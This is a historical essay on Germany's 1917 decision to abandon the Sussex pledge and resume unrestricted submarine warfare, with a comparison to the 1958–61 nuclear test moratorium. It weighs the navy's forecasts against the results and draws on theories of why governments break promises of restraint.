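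The committee's majority held that the fundamental cause was the belief that submarines would bring a certain and quick victory. The historian Holger Herwig also stresses the navy's forecasts, but he finds a mixture of motives among the campaign's supporters, including revenge for the blockade, fear of another winter and hopes of conquest. In his view, the navy won because its experts decided what the argument would be about. Once everyone was debating British tonnage and wheat, they stopped considering other choices, and even opponents such as Helfferich argued over the navy's statistics. This is slightly overstated, because Helfferich had also warned of American loans, American troops and a boycott of Germany after the war, but it describes the final days well, when his telegram to Pless dealt mostly with shipping and grain.

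The leaders needed only to think that the submarines offered a better chance than anything else they had, even if they doubted the forecast. Ludendorff discounted it, and the chancellor thought that nobody could prove it right or wrong. Newbolt adds that the success of the campaign under the cruiser rules made it hard to refuse the navy more freedom. By German figures, submarines sank 416,000 tons in December 1916, four times as much as in June. That success could also have been a reason to keep the pledge, since Germany was already doing serious damage without bringing America into the war. The navy answered that only an unrestricted campaign would defeat Britain in time.

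Colonel Max Bauer, one of Ludendorff's staff officers, said that America would have entered the war even without the decision, to prevent a German victory. Wilson's conduct makes this doubtful. Even after he broke off relations with Germany in February, he tried to avoid war by arming American merchant ships and staying neutral.

Ludendorff admitted in writing that he would have seen the whole situation differently if he had been able to count on the collapse of one of Germany's enemies. Bethmann Hollweg replied that they had both known a revolution in Russia was possible but that neither could have known when it would come. The Tsar fell in March 1917, about six weeks after Germany began the new submarine campaign.

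## Was the navy's calculation right, and what did the reversal cost?

The navy was right about how many ships its submarines would sink, but wrong about how the losses would affect Britain. From February to June 1917 the submarines sank slightly more than Admiral Holtzendorff had promised. Britain did not ask for peace, because it used its remaining ships better than he expected and could draw on American credit, food and warships. The campaign brought the United States into the war just as Britain was running out of dollars and Russia was sliding into revolution. Germany would probably have done better to keep the Sussex pledge, though it might still have lost the war.

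### How Holtzendorff reached 39 percent

Holtzendorff (1916) made his case in a letter to Hindenburg dated 22 December, with a much longer memorandum enclosed. He argued that Germany had to force a decision before August 1917, because a war that ended in general exhaustion would be fatal to the country. British shipping and money kept France and Italy fighting. If Germany could destroy enough of that shipping before the next harvest, Britain would have to give in and the others would follow.

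He started from a British merchant fleet of about 20 million tons. From this he subtracted 8.6 million tons in military use, half a million in coastal trade, a million under repair and 2 million lent to Britain's allies, which left about 8 million. Port statistics for the summer of 1916 suggested a lower figure of 6.75 million. He added 900,000 tons of other Entente shipping and about 3 million tons of neutral shipping to the lower figure, and concluded that about 10.75 million tons kept Britain supplied.

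| Step | Tons |
|---|---|
| Shipping that supplied Britain | 10,750,000 |
| Sinkings in five months, at 600,000 a month | 3,000,000 |
| Neutral shipping frightened away, two-fifths of 3 million | 1,200,000 |
| Total loss | 4,200,000, or 39 percent |

In a second English translation, Holtzendorff (1916), in *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*, British traffic falls to 39 percent of its former level. This must be a mistake, because the same passage later refers to three-fifths remaining.

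Holtzendorff also estimated that submarines following the cruiser rules would sink 400,000 tons a month, or 2 million tons in five months, about 18 percent of the total. He did not expect them to frighten neutrals away. By his figures, dropping the pledge would deprive Britain of an extra 2.2 million tons, more than half of it from neutral ships scared out of the trade. He therefore wanted the campaign to begin on the day Germany announced it, because neutral shipowners might keep sailing if their governments had time to negotiate with Britain.

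Holtzendorff wrote that Britain could not bear a loss of 39 percent. His letter contains no calculation to show this, only reasons for thinking Britain was close to its limit. The North American harvest had failed, so from February Britain would have to fetch grain from as far away as Australia, tying up another 720,000 tons of shipping. He thought Britain could not ration bread as Germany had, because it lacked the officials and its people lacked the discipline. Denmark and the Netherlands would stop sending butter and margarine. Without Scandinavian timber to hold up the roofs of its mines, Britain would produce less coal, and therefore less steel and fewer shells. He promised that Britain would sue for peace within five months.

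The subtraction was also flawed. The 400,000 tons a month that he used for comparison matches the total that submarines were sinking in all waters, including the Mediterranean. But he subtracted all the expected losses from the shipping that supplied Britain, as if every ship sunk would be one of those. His letter makes no allowance for new ships or for ships that Britain might move from military to civilian work.

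### The authors and their record

Holtzendorff left most of the work to others. Herwig names the principal authors as Richard Fuss, who worked for a bank in Magdeburg, Hermann Levy, an economics professor at Heidelberg, and two grain merchants, Hermann Weil and Henry Newman. They took their figures from sources such as Lloyd's Register, British newspapers, parliamentary debates and grain trade journals. Levy relied on a British royal commission of 1903–05 for his view that wheat mattered far more than any other cereal. The group calculated that Britain's supplies and reserves of wheat would last only twelve and a half weeks.

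After the war, the German parliamentary committee harshly criticized these experts. Its majority report, reprinted by Gay, described Levy, without naming him, as no particular authority on world trade and his colleagues as little known. The navy had consulted nobody from the shipping trade, although its argument was about shipping, and most of the people it did consult already supported the campaign. The committee had the advantage of hindsight, but its complaint about the missing shipping experts is a good one, because they might have asked how much cargo Britain could carry with fewer ships.

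The navy also had a poor forecasting record. According to Bethmann Hollweg's memoir, Tirpitz and the head of the Admiralty Staff said in 1915 that Britain would yield six weeks into a campaign that spared neutral ships. The navy stayed confident because it could blame that forecast's failure on the restrictions and had never been allowed to test its six-month forecast of 1916, which depended on lifting them.

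### Why the navy discounted America and convoys

Holtzendorff called war with the United States so serious that Germany should do everything to avoid it except give up the weapon that promised victory. But he argued that American help would come too late, because troops could not cross the Atlantic in large numbers without ships and American money could not make up for a lack of them. German merchant ships sheltering in American ports might have filled the gap, but their crews had arranged to damage them, and he thought the Americans would struggle to find sailors for the rest. He expected that once Britain had asked for peace, the United States, fighting alone, would have no way to hurt Germany and would want to resume normal trade.

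Nearly all of this depended on the five-month forecast. If Britain was still fighting in August, the Americans would have time to repair the ships, train an army and bring it over. The committee found that Germany's leaders had examined whether their resources would last for the immediate future, but had not examined what would happen if the summer of 1917 passed without peace.

The longer memorandum also discussed convoys, groups of merchant ships escorted by warships. Holtzendorff expected bad weather and inexperienced captains to make them hard to manage. He thought every ship would have to travel at the speed of the slowest, and that they would congest the ports by arriving together. He also wrote that convoys "would be a most welcome sight" for a submarine, since they would offer it many targets at once.

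These objections had some merit, and the British Admiralty had doubts of its own. In the preface to his last volume of *Naval Operations*, Newbolt (1931) refers to the "cares and perplexities" that delayed a general convoy system. But the German planners assumed the difficulties would persist, even though the British had strong reasons to solve them.

### Helfferich's objections

Helfferich, the vice-chancellor, had been attacking the navy's figures since the previous spring. In October 1916 he told the Reichstag's budget committee that submarines might well reduce the British shipping available for private trade from 12 million tons to 8 million in six to eight months. But before the war Germany had carried much of its own trade and a good share of other countries' with little more than 5 million tons. Britain could also take ships back from the army and navy in an emergency. He concluded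 that nobody could say with certainty that Britain would have to stop fighting after six or eight months. He warned the deputies not to underestimate British tenacity or organising ability.

He was equally doubtful about the navy's promise to keep an American army out of Europe. The Entente had about 400,000 men at Salonika, in northern Greece, and had carried all of them and their supplies through a sea full of German submarines. He pointed out that troopships had much better protection than ordinary steamers. American steelworks produced 40 million tons a year, nearly three times Germany's output, and could make far more weapons if the country entered the war.

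In his telegram to Pless on 9 January 1917, Helfferich accepted the navy's estimate of British grain stocks but attacked its conclusion. He argued that a neutral United States would sell Britain only the grain it had to spare, but that as an ally it would treat a British defeat as its own and might eat less in order to send more. He calculated that if Americans cut their normal consumption by a tenth, they would free 1.7 million tons of grain, enough to feed Britain for three months. Even if submarines sank half of it, the rest might save Britain. He concluded that an unrestricted campaign could leave Britain with more bread than one under the cruiser rules, though he admitted that this sounded paradoxical.

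He found a similar weakness in the navy's expectation that 1.2 million tons of neutral shipping would stay in port out of caution. If the campaign drove seafaring neutrals into the war, their ships would no longer stay in port for that reason, and much of the expected effect would disappear.

### Forecast against result

The best month-by-month figures available for this report come from a book by V. R. Tarrant, quoted in the forum discussion started by historydavid. They cover British, Entente and neutral ships sunk by submarines and the mines they laid.

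| Month in 1917 | Forecast, tons | Sunk, tons |
|---|---|---|
| February | 600,000 | 520,412 |
| March | 600,000 | 564,497 |
| April | 600,000 | 860,334 |
| May | 600,000 | 616,316 |
| June | 600,000 | 696,725 |
| Total | 3,000,000 | 3,258,284 |

Herwig's figures are slightly different. He says that in the full memorandum the navy allowed for a drop to 500,000 tons a month after the first four months, as fewer ships put to sea. He gives actual monthly averages of 629,862 tons for the first four months and 506,069 for the next two, though the second looks low beside Tarrant's total for June. By either set of figures, the submarines sank the tonnage the navy had forecast.

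April was the worst month for merchant shipping in either world war. In a separate study of the campaign, Herwig counts 458 ships sunk that month. When the American admiral William Sims reached London, Admiral Jellicoe, the professional head of the Royal Navy, told him that the Germans would win unless Britain could stop these losses, and that he saw no way to do it. On 27 April Jellicoe warned that the government's policy was "heading straight for disaster".

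Schultz-Bromberg, the dissenting member of the German committee, used Jellicoe's talk with Sims to argue that the campaign had failed only narrowly. The danger was real, and German leaders were not absurd to hope for success. But Jellicoe was describing what would happen if sinkings continued at the same rate, not a country about to surrender. On 1 August, the date by which Holtzendorff had promised peace, Britain was not negotiating and had no general shortage of bread.

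### Why Britain held out

For the first five months of the campaign, Britain depended mainly on using its existing ships and food more carefully. Its best-known responses to the submarine came too late to explain why it was still fighting in August 1917. The first convoy sailed in May, and the system was not really under way until the summer. That year the government also gave county officials the power to make farmers plough up about a million acres of grassland, but most of the extra grain could not reach the mills before the autumn.

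Holtzendorff had counted tons of shipping, but the ships' cargo mattered more. Britain needed about 15,000 tons of grain a day, which Herwig points out four ships could deliver. The government gave grain priority over less urgent cargoes. It also concentrated its ships on the short Atlantic route, so it never needed most of the long voyages to Australia that Holtzendorff had included in his calculation. Britain could also requisition neutral ships and German ships held in port. Herwig puts the world's merchant tonnage at about twice the British total.

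There was also more American wheat than the Germans expected. Their experts treated the poor harvest of 1916, about 640 million bushels, as normal, although the three previous harvests had averaged around 900 million. The 1917 crop was no better, but Americans still had large stocks from 1915, as Helfferich had told the Reichstag. In 1917–18 they exported almost a million tons more wheat and rye than before the war. This fits his warning that America would find extra grain for Britain if it entered the war.

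The British also accepted controls. Millers mixed other flours with wheat to make "war bread", which saved about thirteen weeks' supply of wheat flour in 1917–18. The government introduced mild rationing, subsidised basic foods and eventually bought and sold 85 percent of the food people ate. Beer, sugar, butter and cheese became scarcer and more expensive, but working-class families ate about as much bread, beef and milk as before the war. Builders put off new houses, which left more timber for the mines. Holtzendorff had predicted unemployment and riots, but Britain was so short of workers that it recruited 350,000 women, boys, disabled men and prisoners of war for its farms alone.

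German diplomacy weakened the plan further. Soon after the campaign began, Germany made agreements that let the Netherlands, Denmark and the rest of Scandinavia keep trading with Britain, including in food and wood. Germany had political reasons not to drive these neighbours into the war, but Holtzendorff had expected to cut off their butter and timber. The committee confirmed that the campaign frightened away less neutral shipping than the navy had assumed.

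Convoys then kept the submarines from winning even over a longer period. A convoy is not much easier to find in a large ocean than a single ship, so submarines met fewer targets, and they had to face escorts when they attacked. The first convoys had twelve to twenty ships, and later ones thirty or forty. Herwig reports that 95,000 ships crossed the Atlantic in convoy and only 393, about one in 240, were lost to submarines or other causes. The ports also avoided congestion. Convoys arrived at predictable times, so dockers and railways could prepare for them, and special battalions of transport workers helped to unload the ships.

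The convoys needed destroyers, which are small, fast warships, as escorts, and the United States had them. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Analyzing Germany's Downfall* (2018), the American navy sent destroyers to Britain soon after joining the war, and American ports became assembly points for convoys. Germany's reversal therefore led to part of the defence that defeated its submarines.

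A larger German submarine fleet might have done better. In 1917 about a third of the boats were under repair and another third were travelling to or from their stations, leaving only about 32 on patrol in northern waters and the Atlantic at any one time. Fuss, who helped write the memorandum, later conceded that "the U-war was never unrestricted". By the end of the war Germany had lost 199 submarines at sea with 5,249 men, half of the service.

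### How the United States entered the war

In a note of 31 January 1917, Germany closed large areas of sea around Britain, France and Italy and in the eastern Mediterranean. After a short period of grace, submarines would attack any ship found there. Bernstorff (1917), in *Germany's Policy of Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*, enclosed the terms on which Germany would still tolerate regular American passenger steamers. One ship a week could sail in each direction, arriving at Falmouth on a Sunday and leaving on a Wednesday. Owners had to paint the ship with red and white stripes a metre wide and fly a chequered flag from each mast, and the American government had to guarantee that it carried no contraband.

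Washington had refused a similar scheme for marked ships in 1915, when Germany offered it as a concession. It was even less likely to accept one after nine months under Germany's promise to warn every merchant ship. Wilson broke off relations on 3 February, but he did not ask Congress for war. He seems to have hoped that Germany would not carry out its threat against American ships.

Two further shocks ended that hope. On 16 January, a week after the decision at Pless, Foreign Secretary Zimmermann had sent a telegram offering Mexico an alliance if the United States went to war with Germany. Mexico was to recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. British naval intelligence intercepted and decoded the telegram and passed it to the Americans in late February. Newspapers published it on 1 March. Many Americans suspected it was a British forgery until Zimmermann admitted two days later that it was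 genuine.

In mid-March, submarines sank three American steamers, the *Vigilancia*, the *City of Memphis* and the *Illinois*, and several of the *Vigilancia*'s crew drowned. On 20 March every member of Wilson's cabinet favoured war. Congress declared it on 6 April, by 82 votes to 6 in the Senate and 373 to 50 in the House. The telegram made it much easier for Wilson to unite the country, but Zimmermann had sent it only because he expected the decision to resume unrestricted submarine warfare to bring America into the war.

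For several weeks Germany tried to act as if it were not at war with the United States. According to Herwig, the Admiralty Staff authorised attacks on American ships around the British Isles only by 22 May.

Holtzendorff was right that American soldiers would arrive slowly. According to Herwig, only 225,000 were in France at the end of 1917. But by the summer of 1918 half a million were at the front and 10,000 more were landing each day. Submarines torpedoed no troopships on their way to France. Almost half of the 962,000 men whom the American navy escorted across the Atlantic travelled in eighteen large German liners that the United States had seized in its ports. The German crews had damaged the liners, which delayed them but did not disable them for long.

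The United States also gained more merchant shipping than it lost. The New York World calculated that in the first year of the campaign, submarines, mines and raiders sank 69 American ships totaling 171,061 tons, and more than 300 people died. In the same period the United States seized 107 German and Austrian ships, for a net gain of 515,435 tons.

Germany gambled again in the spring of 1918, when the Supreme Army Command attacked in France in the hope of winning before the Americans could arrive in strength. Gay judges that the offensive used up Germany's best troops and left the rest outnumbered. At the end of September the generals told the Kaiser that the war was lost.

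### Would restraint have served Germany better?

The military benefit of dropping the pledge was smaller than the total sinkings suggest. Holtzendorff himself assumed that submarines could go on sinking 400,000 tons a month under the cruiser rules, or 2 million tons by the end of June. On that assumption, the unrestricted campaign added about 1.26 million tons. The United States seized ships totaling about 686,500 tons, more than half of this gain, though the comparison is rough because some of those ships needed months of repairs. The gain may also have been larger, because sinkings under the rules were already down to 328,391 tons in January 1917 and might have fallen further as Britain armed more merchant ships. Even so, the increase in sinkings was fairly modest for a decision that brought the United States into the war.

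At the time, Britain was finding it hard to pay for American goods. Mental Floss summarises figures prepared by the economist John Maynard Keynes, then a British Treasury official. From May to September 1916, Britain spent $1 billion in America and borrowed two-fifths of it there. Keynes expected it to spend another $1.5 billion between October and the following March, and to borrow five-sixths of that. Britain was running down its saleable gold and American securities, and depended increasingly on Americans' willingness to lend.

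In late November 1916 the American central bank made it harder for Britain to borrow in the United States. J. P. Morgan, Britain's banker in New York, was trying to sell short-term British Treasury notes to American banks, and the Federal Reserve Board opposed the sale. *Morgans' and British Securities* (1916), a report in the Dominion, described this opposition as a veto. On 4 December the British finance minister, Reginald McKenna, told Parliament that the government had dropped the plan to sell the notes, and one member complained of the damage to British credit (Hansard, 1916).

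The German committee's majority saw the warning as pressure on the Entente to make peace, and was certain that Wilson had approved it. In its annual report, the Federal Reserve Board (1917) gave a banking reason instead. American investors and institutions already held about $2 billion in foreign securities issued since the war began, and the Board wanted banks to keep their money readily available. It would rather see exports fall than banks lend too much abroad. Both motives could have been at work, and either one was dangerous for Britain.

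Papers Past's *Misunderstood* reports that the Board withdrew its warning on 9 March 1917, saying that people had misunderstood it and that it now endorsed investment in foreign loans. By then Wilson had broken off relations with Germany. After America declared war on 6 April, its government could itself lend to the Entente. Pyne's *What If the United States Had Remained Neutral During World War I?* quotes the historian David Stevenson, who found that when America entered the war, Britain could pay for only three more weeks of purchases there. Stevenson thought that without American entry, economic paralysis and the Russian revolution would probably have forced the Entente into an unfavourable compromise at best.

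Holtzendorff had dismissed American money because it could not replace ships. But Britain needed dollars to fill the ships it had, and it might soon have been unable to buy the cargoes that Germany was trying to sink.

The Russian revolution makes the timing look even worse. If the German government had waited until mid-March, somewhat longer than Helfferich had asked, it would have known that one of its main enemies was in serious trouble. Holtzendorff's deadline ruled out that delay, but the deadline rested on his belief that he could predict the month in which Britain would collapse.

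This counterfactual calls for caution because Britain would not necessarily have stopped buying when it ran out of easily available dollars. The Board's warning concerned banks and left private investors free to take the risk. American exports in 1916 were worth almost 5.5 billion dollars, so a collapse of Entente orders would have hurt many farmers and manufacturers, who would have pressed Washington to make lending easier. House had already told Bernstorff that Wilson could not force Britain to obey the law at sea because Americans would not tolerate any disturbance to their trade. Britain might also have cut its purchases and fought on with fewer supplies.

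Wilson might have turned against Germany anyway. Helfferich, who had opposed the campaign, still thought after the war that American mediation could not have produced a peace acceptable to Germany and might have led to war. He pointed to a December 1916 interview in which Lansing said that America was close to war. Newbolt's *German Naval Policy, 1916‑1917* lends this suspicion some support by describing House's conditional offer in early 1916 to bring America into the war on the Entente's side. But Newbolt adds that relations between Washington and London became much less cordial when the British did not take up the offer. By the end of 1916, the offer was a poor guide to what Wilson would do. Even without successful mediation, restraint could have helped Germany by leaving Britain short of money and without an American army to support it.

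The strongest argument for the campaign is that waiting was too dangerous for Germany, which faced hunger at home and expected attacks in the spring. Nobody in Berlin could count on a revolution in Russia or knew exactly how few dollars Britain had left. Yet Germany fought on for another 19 months with the United States against it, so it could probably have lasted several months more with the United States neutral, while its submarines continued to sink ships under the cruiser rules.

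Even with restraint, a German victory would have been uncertain. A compromise peace was more likely, and Germany's leaders would have had to give up some of their war aims to get it. Bethmann Hollweg told the committee that American entry had ruined Germany in the end but had not made disaster inevitable, because chances to negotiate seemed to reappear in mid-1917.

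## What makes a government break a promise of restraint?

A government is likely to break a promise of restraint when the people who decide expect to lose by keeping it and see some chance of winning by breaking it. Even a penalty they expect may not stop them. Germany's leaders gave the Sussex pledge because of the risk of war with the United States, but eight months later, in January 1917, they accepted that risk.

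### A simple decision rule

Suppose a government has promised not to use a weapon and faces a penalty if it does. It keeps the promise as long as

S ≥ pV + (1 − p)D

S is the value the government expects from continuing under restraint, V is the value of victory, and D is the value of defeat. The government estimates a probability p that the weapon will bring victory before the penalty takes effect. The right-hand side is therefore the average result of breaking the promise. The table uses invented numbers, with V at 100 throughout.

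| Situation | S | p | D | Value of breaking the promise | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable outlook | 40 | 0.3 | 0 | 30 | Yes |
| Worse outlook | 20 | 0.3 | 0 | 30 | No |
| More faith in the weapon | 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 50 | No |
| Worse outlook, harsher penalty | 20 | 0.3 | −20 | 16 | Yes |

Restraint fails when S drops from 40 to 20, even though the weapon is no better and the penalty is no milder. It also fails if S stays at 40 and p rises to 0.5.

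Breaking the promise is the better choice once p exceeds (S − D)/(V − D). With the numbers above, that threshold is 40 percent when S is 40 and 20 percent when S is 20. If S falls to D, any chance of victory is enough. The penalty deters only to the extent that S exceeds D, and that gap can close because the government's own prospects get worse. A harsher penalty can reopen the gap, but only if the other side has something worse to threaten, and Wilson had already made his largest threat in April 1916.

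The rule leaves out many possibilities, such as a campaign that ends in a compromise. Its terms are also beliefs that nobody can measure. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) makes this point about threats in general, arguing that logic alone cannot show whether a threat will work because the victim's estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective.

In Germany, S fell and p rose during 1916, while the American threat stayed the same. Hindenburg's remark that things could not be worse implies that S was almost level with D. For the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, S depended on peace talks, and it collapsed when the Entente refused them. The Reichstag deputy Hanssen noted the change in his diary that December. In the spring, when conservatives asked how he would get an acceptable peace without the submarines, the chancellor had pointed to the attack on Verdun, but he had no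 answer when they asked again in the autumn.

The larger submarine fleet, its recent successes and the poor American harvest all raised p. Ludendorff doubted that the submarines could bring Britain to its knees, but he hoped for a smaller success that seemed more likely, in which a shortage of ships would make Britain ready for a "sensible peace". D may have risen slightly too, because the defeat of Romania freed troops to deal with Denmark and the Netherlands if they joined the war.

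The navy's written case was mostly about p. But when Bethmann Hollweg asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, they responded with an argument about S, asking him where Germany would be in the autumn if exhaustion forced it to beg for peace. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) takes the exchange from the memoir of Count Czernin, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, who published it after the defeat. Anyone can choose numbers afterwards that make the rule fit, so statements like this one matter more than the arithmetic.

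### Threats and promises that bind

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people make threats and promises believable, and argued that someone's power to constrain an opponent may depend on their power to bind themselves. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. With the forfeit added, any higher price would cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

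Carrying out a threat often hurts the threatener, who would rather not do it once the threat has failed, so he has to commit himself in advance and leave few loopholes. Wilson committed himself by telling Congress about his ultimatum. Schelling also advised dividing a large threat into small ones, so that the threatener can prove on the first few violations that he means it. Wilson had only one large threat, and he did not carry it out when a submarine torpedoed the *Marina* without warning.

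A promise needs support whenever it leaves an incentive to cheat. Even if no court can enforce it, both sides may keep it because they expect to make further agreements and value these more than the immediate gain from cheating. They can also remove the incentive. In Schelling's example, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless to both.

Germany kept all its submarines and took delivery of more. Its note of May 1916 also freed it from the pledge if others did not show the same restraint. Bethmann Hollweg still had reason to keep Wilson's trust, because he wanted Wilson to mediate. The generals expected submarines to decide the war within a year and cared much less about Wilson's goodwill.

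Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* distinguishes deterrence, which keeps someone from starting something, from "compellence", his word for making someone act or stop. Making an opponent stop for good is hard because the pressure has to outlast the crisis. It takes a pledge, a guarantee, a hostage or a threat that can be repeated. Wilson obtained a pledge from Germany, but his threat was to break off diplomatic relations, which he could do only once.

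These ideas explain why the German promise was weak, but not why Germany broke it when it did, since the promise was just as weak in May 1916 as in January 1917. A belief that Wilson was bluffing was not the reason either. Schelling comes closer to explaining the decision when he points out that a threat offers a choice only if the other side also believes it will be safe if it complies. Wilson could assure Germany that the United States would stay neutral if the submarines obeyed the rules, but not that American neutrality would save Germany from defeat.

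### The cost of backing down in public

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any point. Backing down hurts a leader politically at home, and these "audience costs" grow the longer the dispute stays public. A public stand is therefore evidence of resolve, because a leader who is bluffing takes a growing risk by maintaining it.

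Wilson's behaviour partly fits. After his speech to Congress, he could hardly ignore an open return by Germany to its old methods of submarine warfare, and he broke off relations three days after Germany announced it. But he had publicly committed himself only to breaking off relations, and he waited two more months before asking for war.

In Germany, the public pushed the government to break the pledge, and few people would have punished the chancellor for breaking his word to Wilson. The government had backed down when it gave the pledge, and keeping it prolonged the embarrassment. According to Newbolt's *German Naval Policy, 1916‑1917*, the League of Landowners and the main association of industrialists already supported a return to unrestricted submarine warfare in 1916. Prince Salm, the president of the Navy League, proclaimed that Germany would benefit if America entered the war.

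Scholars who searched the crises after 1945 for audience costs found hardly any, partly, they argued, because the public cares more about what a policy achieves than about whether leaders keep their word. German opinion in 1916 seems to have been much the same. A public promise helps to bind a government only if an audience it cares about wants the promise kept, and in this case that audience was mostly American.

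### Leaders who gamble when they expect to lose

A leader who expects to lose office over a failing war has little reason to end it, because fighting on might save him, and if it fails he loses only the office he already expected to lose. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, trace the problem to the leader knowing more than citizens do about a foreign conflict. Citizens cannot easily tell whether he is acting in their interest, and their attempts to guard against bad leaders can give some leaders a reason to take risks.

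Goemans and Fey show that a leader may gamble even if everyone has the same information. In their model, a leader stays in power if more than half of the people whose support he needs back him, and their support depends on how the war turns out. Suppose there are 200 such people, and each backs him with a probability equal to the war's outcome, scored from 0 for total defeat to 1 for total victory. By the model's formula, a certain outcome of 0.3 gives him about a 0.2 percent chance of keeping office. A 50-50 gamble between 0 and 0.6 has the same average outcome but gives him a 46 percent chance. A leader who is already safe has an incentive to avoid risk.

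The side that is ahead could prevent the gamble by offering better terms, but in the model it refuses if the result of the war matters more to the losing leader's supporters than to its own. Goemans and Fey think this describes Germany and Britain. Germany's ruling class would not share power with the workers, so it needed land and reparations to reward them for the war. An "insufficient peace" with higher taxes might bring down the monarchy. British leaders expected to win, and they could also offer political reform. In 1918 they more than doubled the electorate.

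The British side of this argument is fairly strong. On 19 December 1916 Lloyd George demanded "complete restitution, full reparation, effectual guarantees", terms that British leaders knew Germany would reject. On 28 December the Cabinet learned that Germany would probably resume unrestricted submarine warfare from March. That warning came too late to influence the speech, but several ministers and commanders already knew of the danger. The Entente still rejected the German peace offer on 30 December.

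Goemans and Fey convincingly reject the idea that Germany's campaign was mainly a signal of resolve, since Germany had sent that signal twice before. But their own explanation has weaknesses. They assume that the gamble did not improve Germany's average prospects, whereas Holtzendorff promised that it would win the war. Anyone who believed him had an ordinary military reason to want the campaign. They also quote Hindenburg as saying "We count upon war with America", while in Newbolt's translation he counts only on the possibility. Both versions show that he accepted the risk, but only the one Goemans and Fey quote makes American entry a settled part of the plan.

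The evidence about fear of revolution comes mostly from historians' descriptions of the German elite over the whole war. According to Newbolt and the parliamentary committee, the leaders at Pless talked mainly about military prospects, shipping and America. It is also hard to say whose office was at stake. Hindenburg was in no danger of dismissal because he was a national hero. Bethmann Hollweg did risk dismissal, but for opposing the campaign. Hanssen wrote that "unless he yields, his days as Chancellor are numbered."

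Downs and Rocke's model of poorly informed citizens may fit Germany better than Goemans and Fey allow, because the navy's censors and inflated figures misled the public. But the misled public was demanding that a reluctant chancellor take the gamble of unrestricted submarine warfare.

The theory still adds to the decision rule, because S and D measure value to the people deciding, whose interests can differ from the country's. If a ruling class expects to lose power after a disappointing peace as surely as after a crushing defeat, S and D are equal for it, even if defeat would be far worse for everyone else.

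### Who had the power to decide

The decision rule treats a government as one person. Theories of bureaucratic politics, which Graham Allison popularized through his study of the Cuban missile crisis, treat policy as the result of bargaining among officials with different interests and unequal power. On this view, a promise can fail because its supporters lose influence, even if the country's position is unchanged.

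German law made a struggle between the chancellor and the chief of staff over submarine warfare likely. The chancellor had the right to advise the Kaiser on political questions, and the chief of staff had the right to advise him on military ones. Submarine warfare was plainly both, so only the Kaiser could settle the dispute. The navy also had its own interest in submarine warfare. At Jutland, at the end of May 1916, the German battle fleet sank several British ships but failed to break British control of the sea. Newbolt thinks this left the Admiralty Staff with no weapon except the submarine.

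The struggle also damaged the search for peace. On 27 May the German government instructed Bernstorff to stop Wilson from making a positive proposal to Germany, because it expected him to suggest a return to the pre-war situation. Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor, and Helfferich later said that Bethmann Hollweg would have accepted such a peace but did not dare to say so. Both men had a motive to claim this after the defeat. If it is true, the chancellor was obstructing a settlement that could have made restraint worthwhile.

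*War is Governance* describes conflicts of interest between elected officials and military commanders, and argues that outside resources are the most effective way to control the people who do the fighting. Bethmann Hollweg was not elected, but he used American threats in much this way in 1915 and 1916, when they gave him an argument against the admirals that he could not have supplied himself. That argument lost its force once the army's leaders were willing to fight America too.

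Bureaucratic politics explains the timing better than the other three theories, because Hindenburg obtained the decision that Falkenhayn had failed to get. But an official's post was a poor guide to his opinion, since Holtzendorff and Capelle both changed their minds while holding the same posts. Changing estimates of S and p explain what these men wanted, and Hindenburg's prestige explains why their view prevailed over the chancellor's.

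### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

If this account is right, restraint should also fail elsewhere when influential people come to see more disadvantages in it, even if the penalty for abandoning it has not changed. The pause in nuclear testing by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union is a useful check because none of them was losing a war. Each government announced its own voluntary halt and could lift it itself.

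In August 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War agreed in Geneva that it was technically possible to supervise a ban on nuclear tests. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), President Eisenhower then offered to stop American tests for a year from the start of treaty talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He would extend the pause a year at a time if an inspection system was working and the countries were making progress on wider arms control.

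The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons on 31 October 1958, before it had finished its current series, and Britain stopped too. The Soviet Union went on testing into November. Eisenhower was therefore free to resume within days, and he declared in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet tests released the United States from its offer. He chose to keep the suspension in place "for the time being", and Soviet testing then stopped.

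During 1959 American officials became less sure that they could detect cheating. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Meeting*, Secretary of State Christian Herter said that December that they had judged the planned system's ability to detect underground tests largely from a single explosion. The physicist Harold Brown advised the head of the Atomic Energy Commission that foolproof detection was impossible and that the United States should resume testing. Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, had already called on television for tests to resume. The suspension had received almost no public debate in its first year, according to Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate*.

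On 29 December, Eisenhower announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the suspension of nuclear testing would expire two days later. The United States considered itself "free to resume" but would give notice first, and its laboratories would continue developing weapons. But neither the United States nor the Soviet Union tested for another 20 months.

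The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had vowed not to resume nuclear testing unilaterally, according to Time's *Nikita Khrushchev* (1961). On 30 August 1961 his government announced that it would resume testing, and it began on 1 September. It cited the crisis over Berlin as its reason. The White House (1961) called this a pretext, saying the Soviet Union had created the crisis itself.

A week later, American intelligence agencies tried to explain the Soviet decision to resume nuclear testing in an assessment published as the U.S. Department of State's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961). They thought that the technical reasons for testing had grown, especially the need to develop defences against missiles. Khrushchev had said that his military leaders were pressing for tests. The agencies thought he also wanted to frighten the West into concessions over Berlin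 after other displays of strength had failed. They believed that he had decided in late July, after many months of preparation at the test sites. The agencies were inferring Soviet motives from outside, but they had little reason to invent military pressure on Khrushchev when their own government was publicly calling him a hypocrite.

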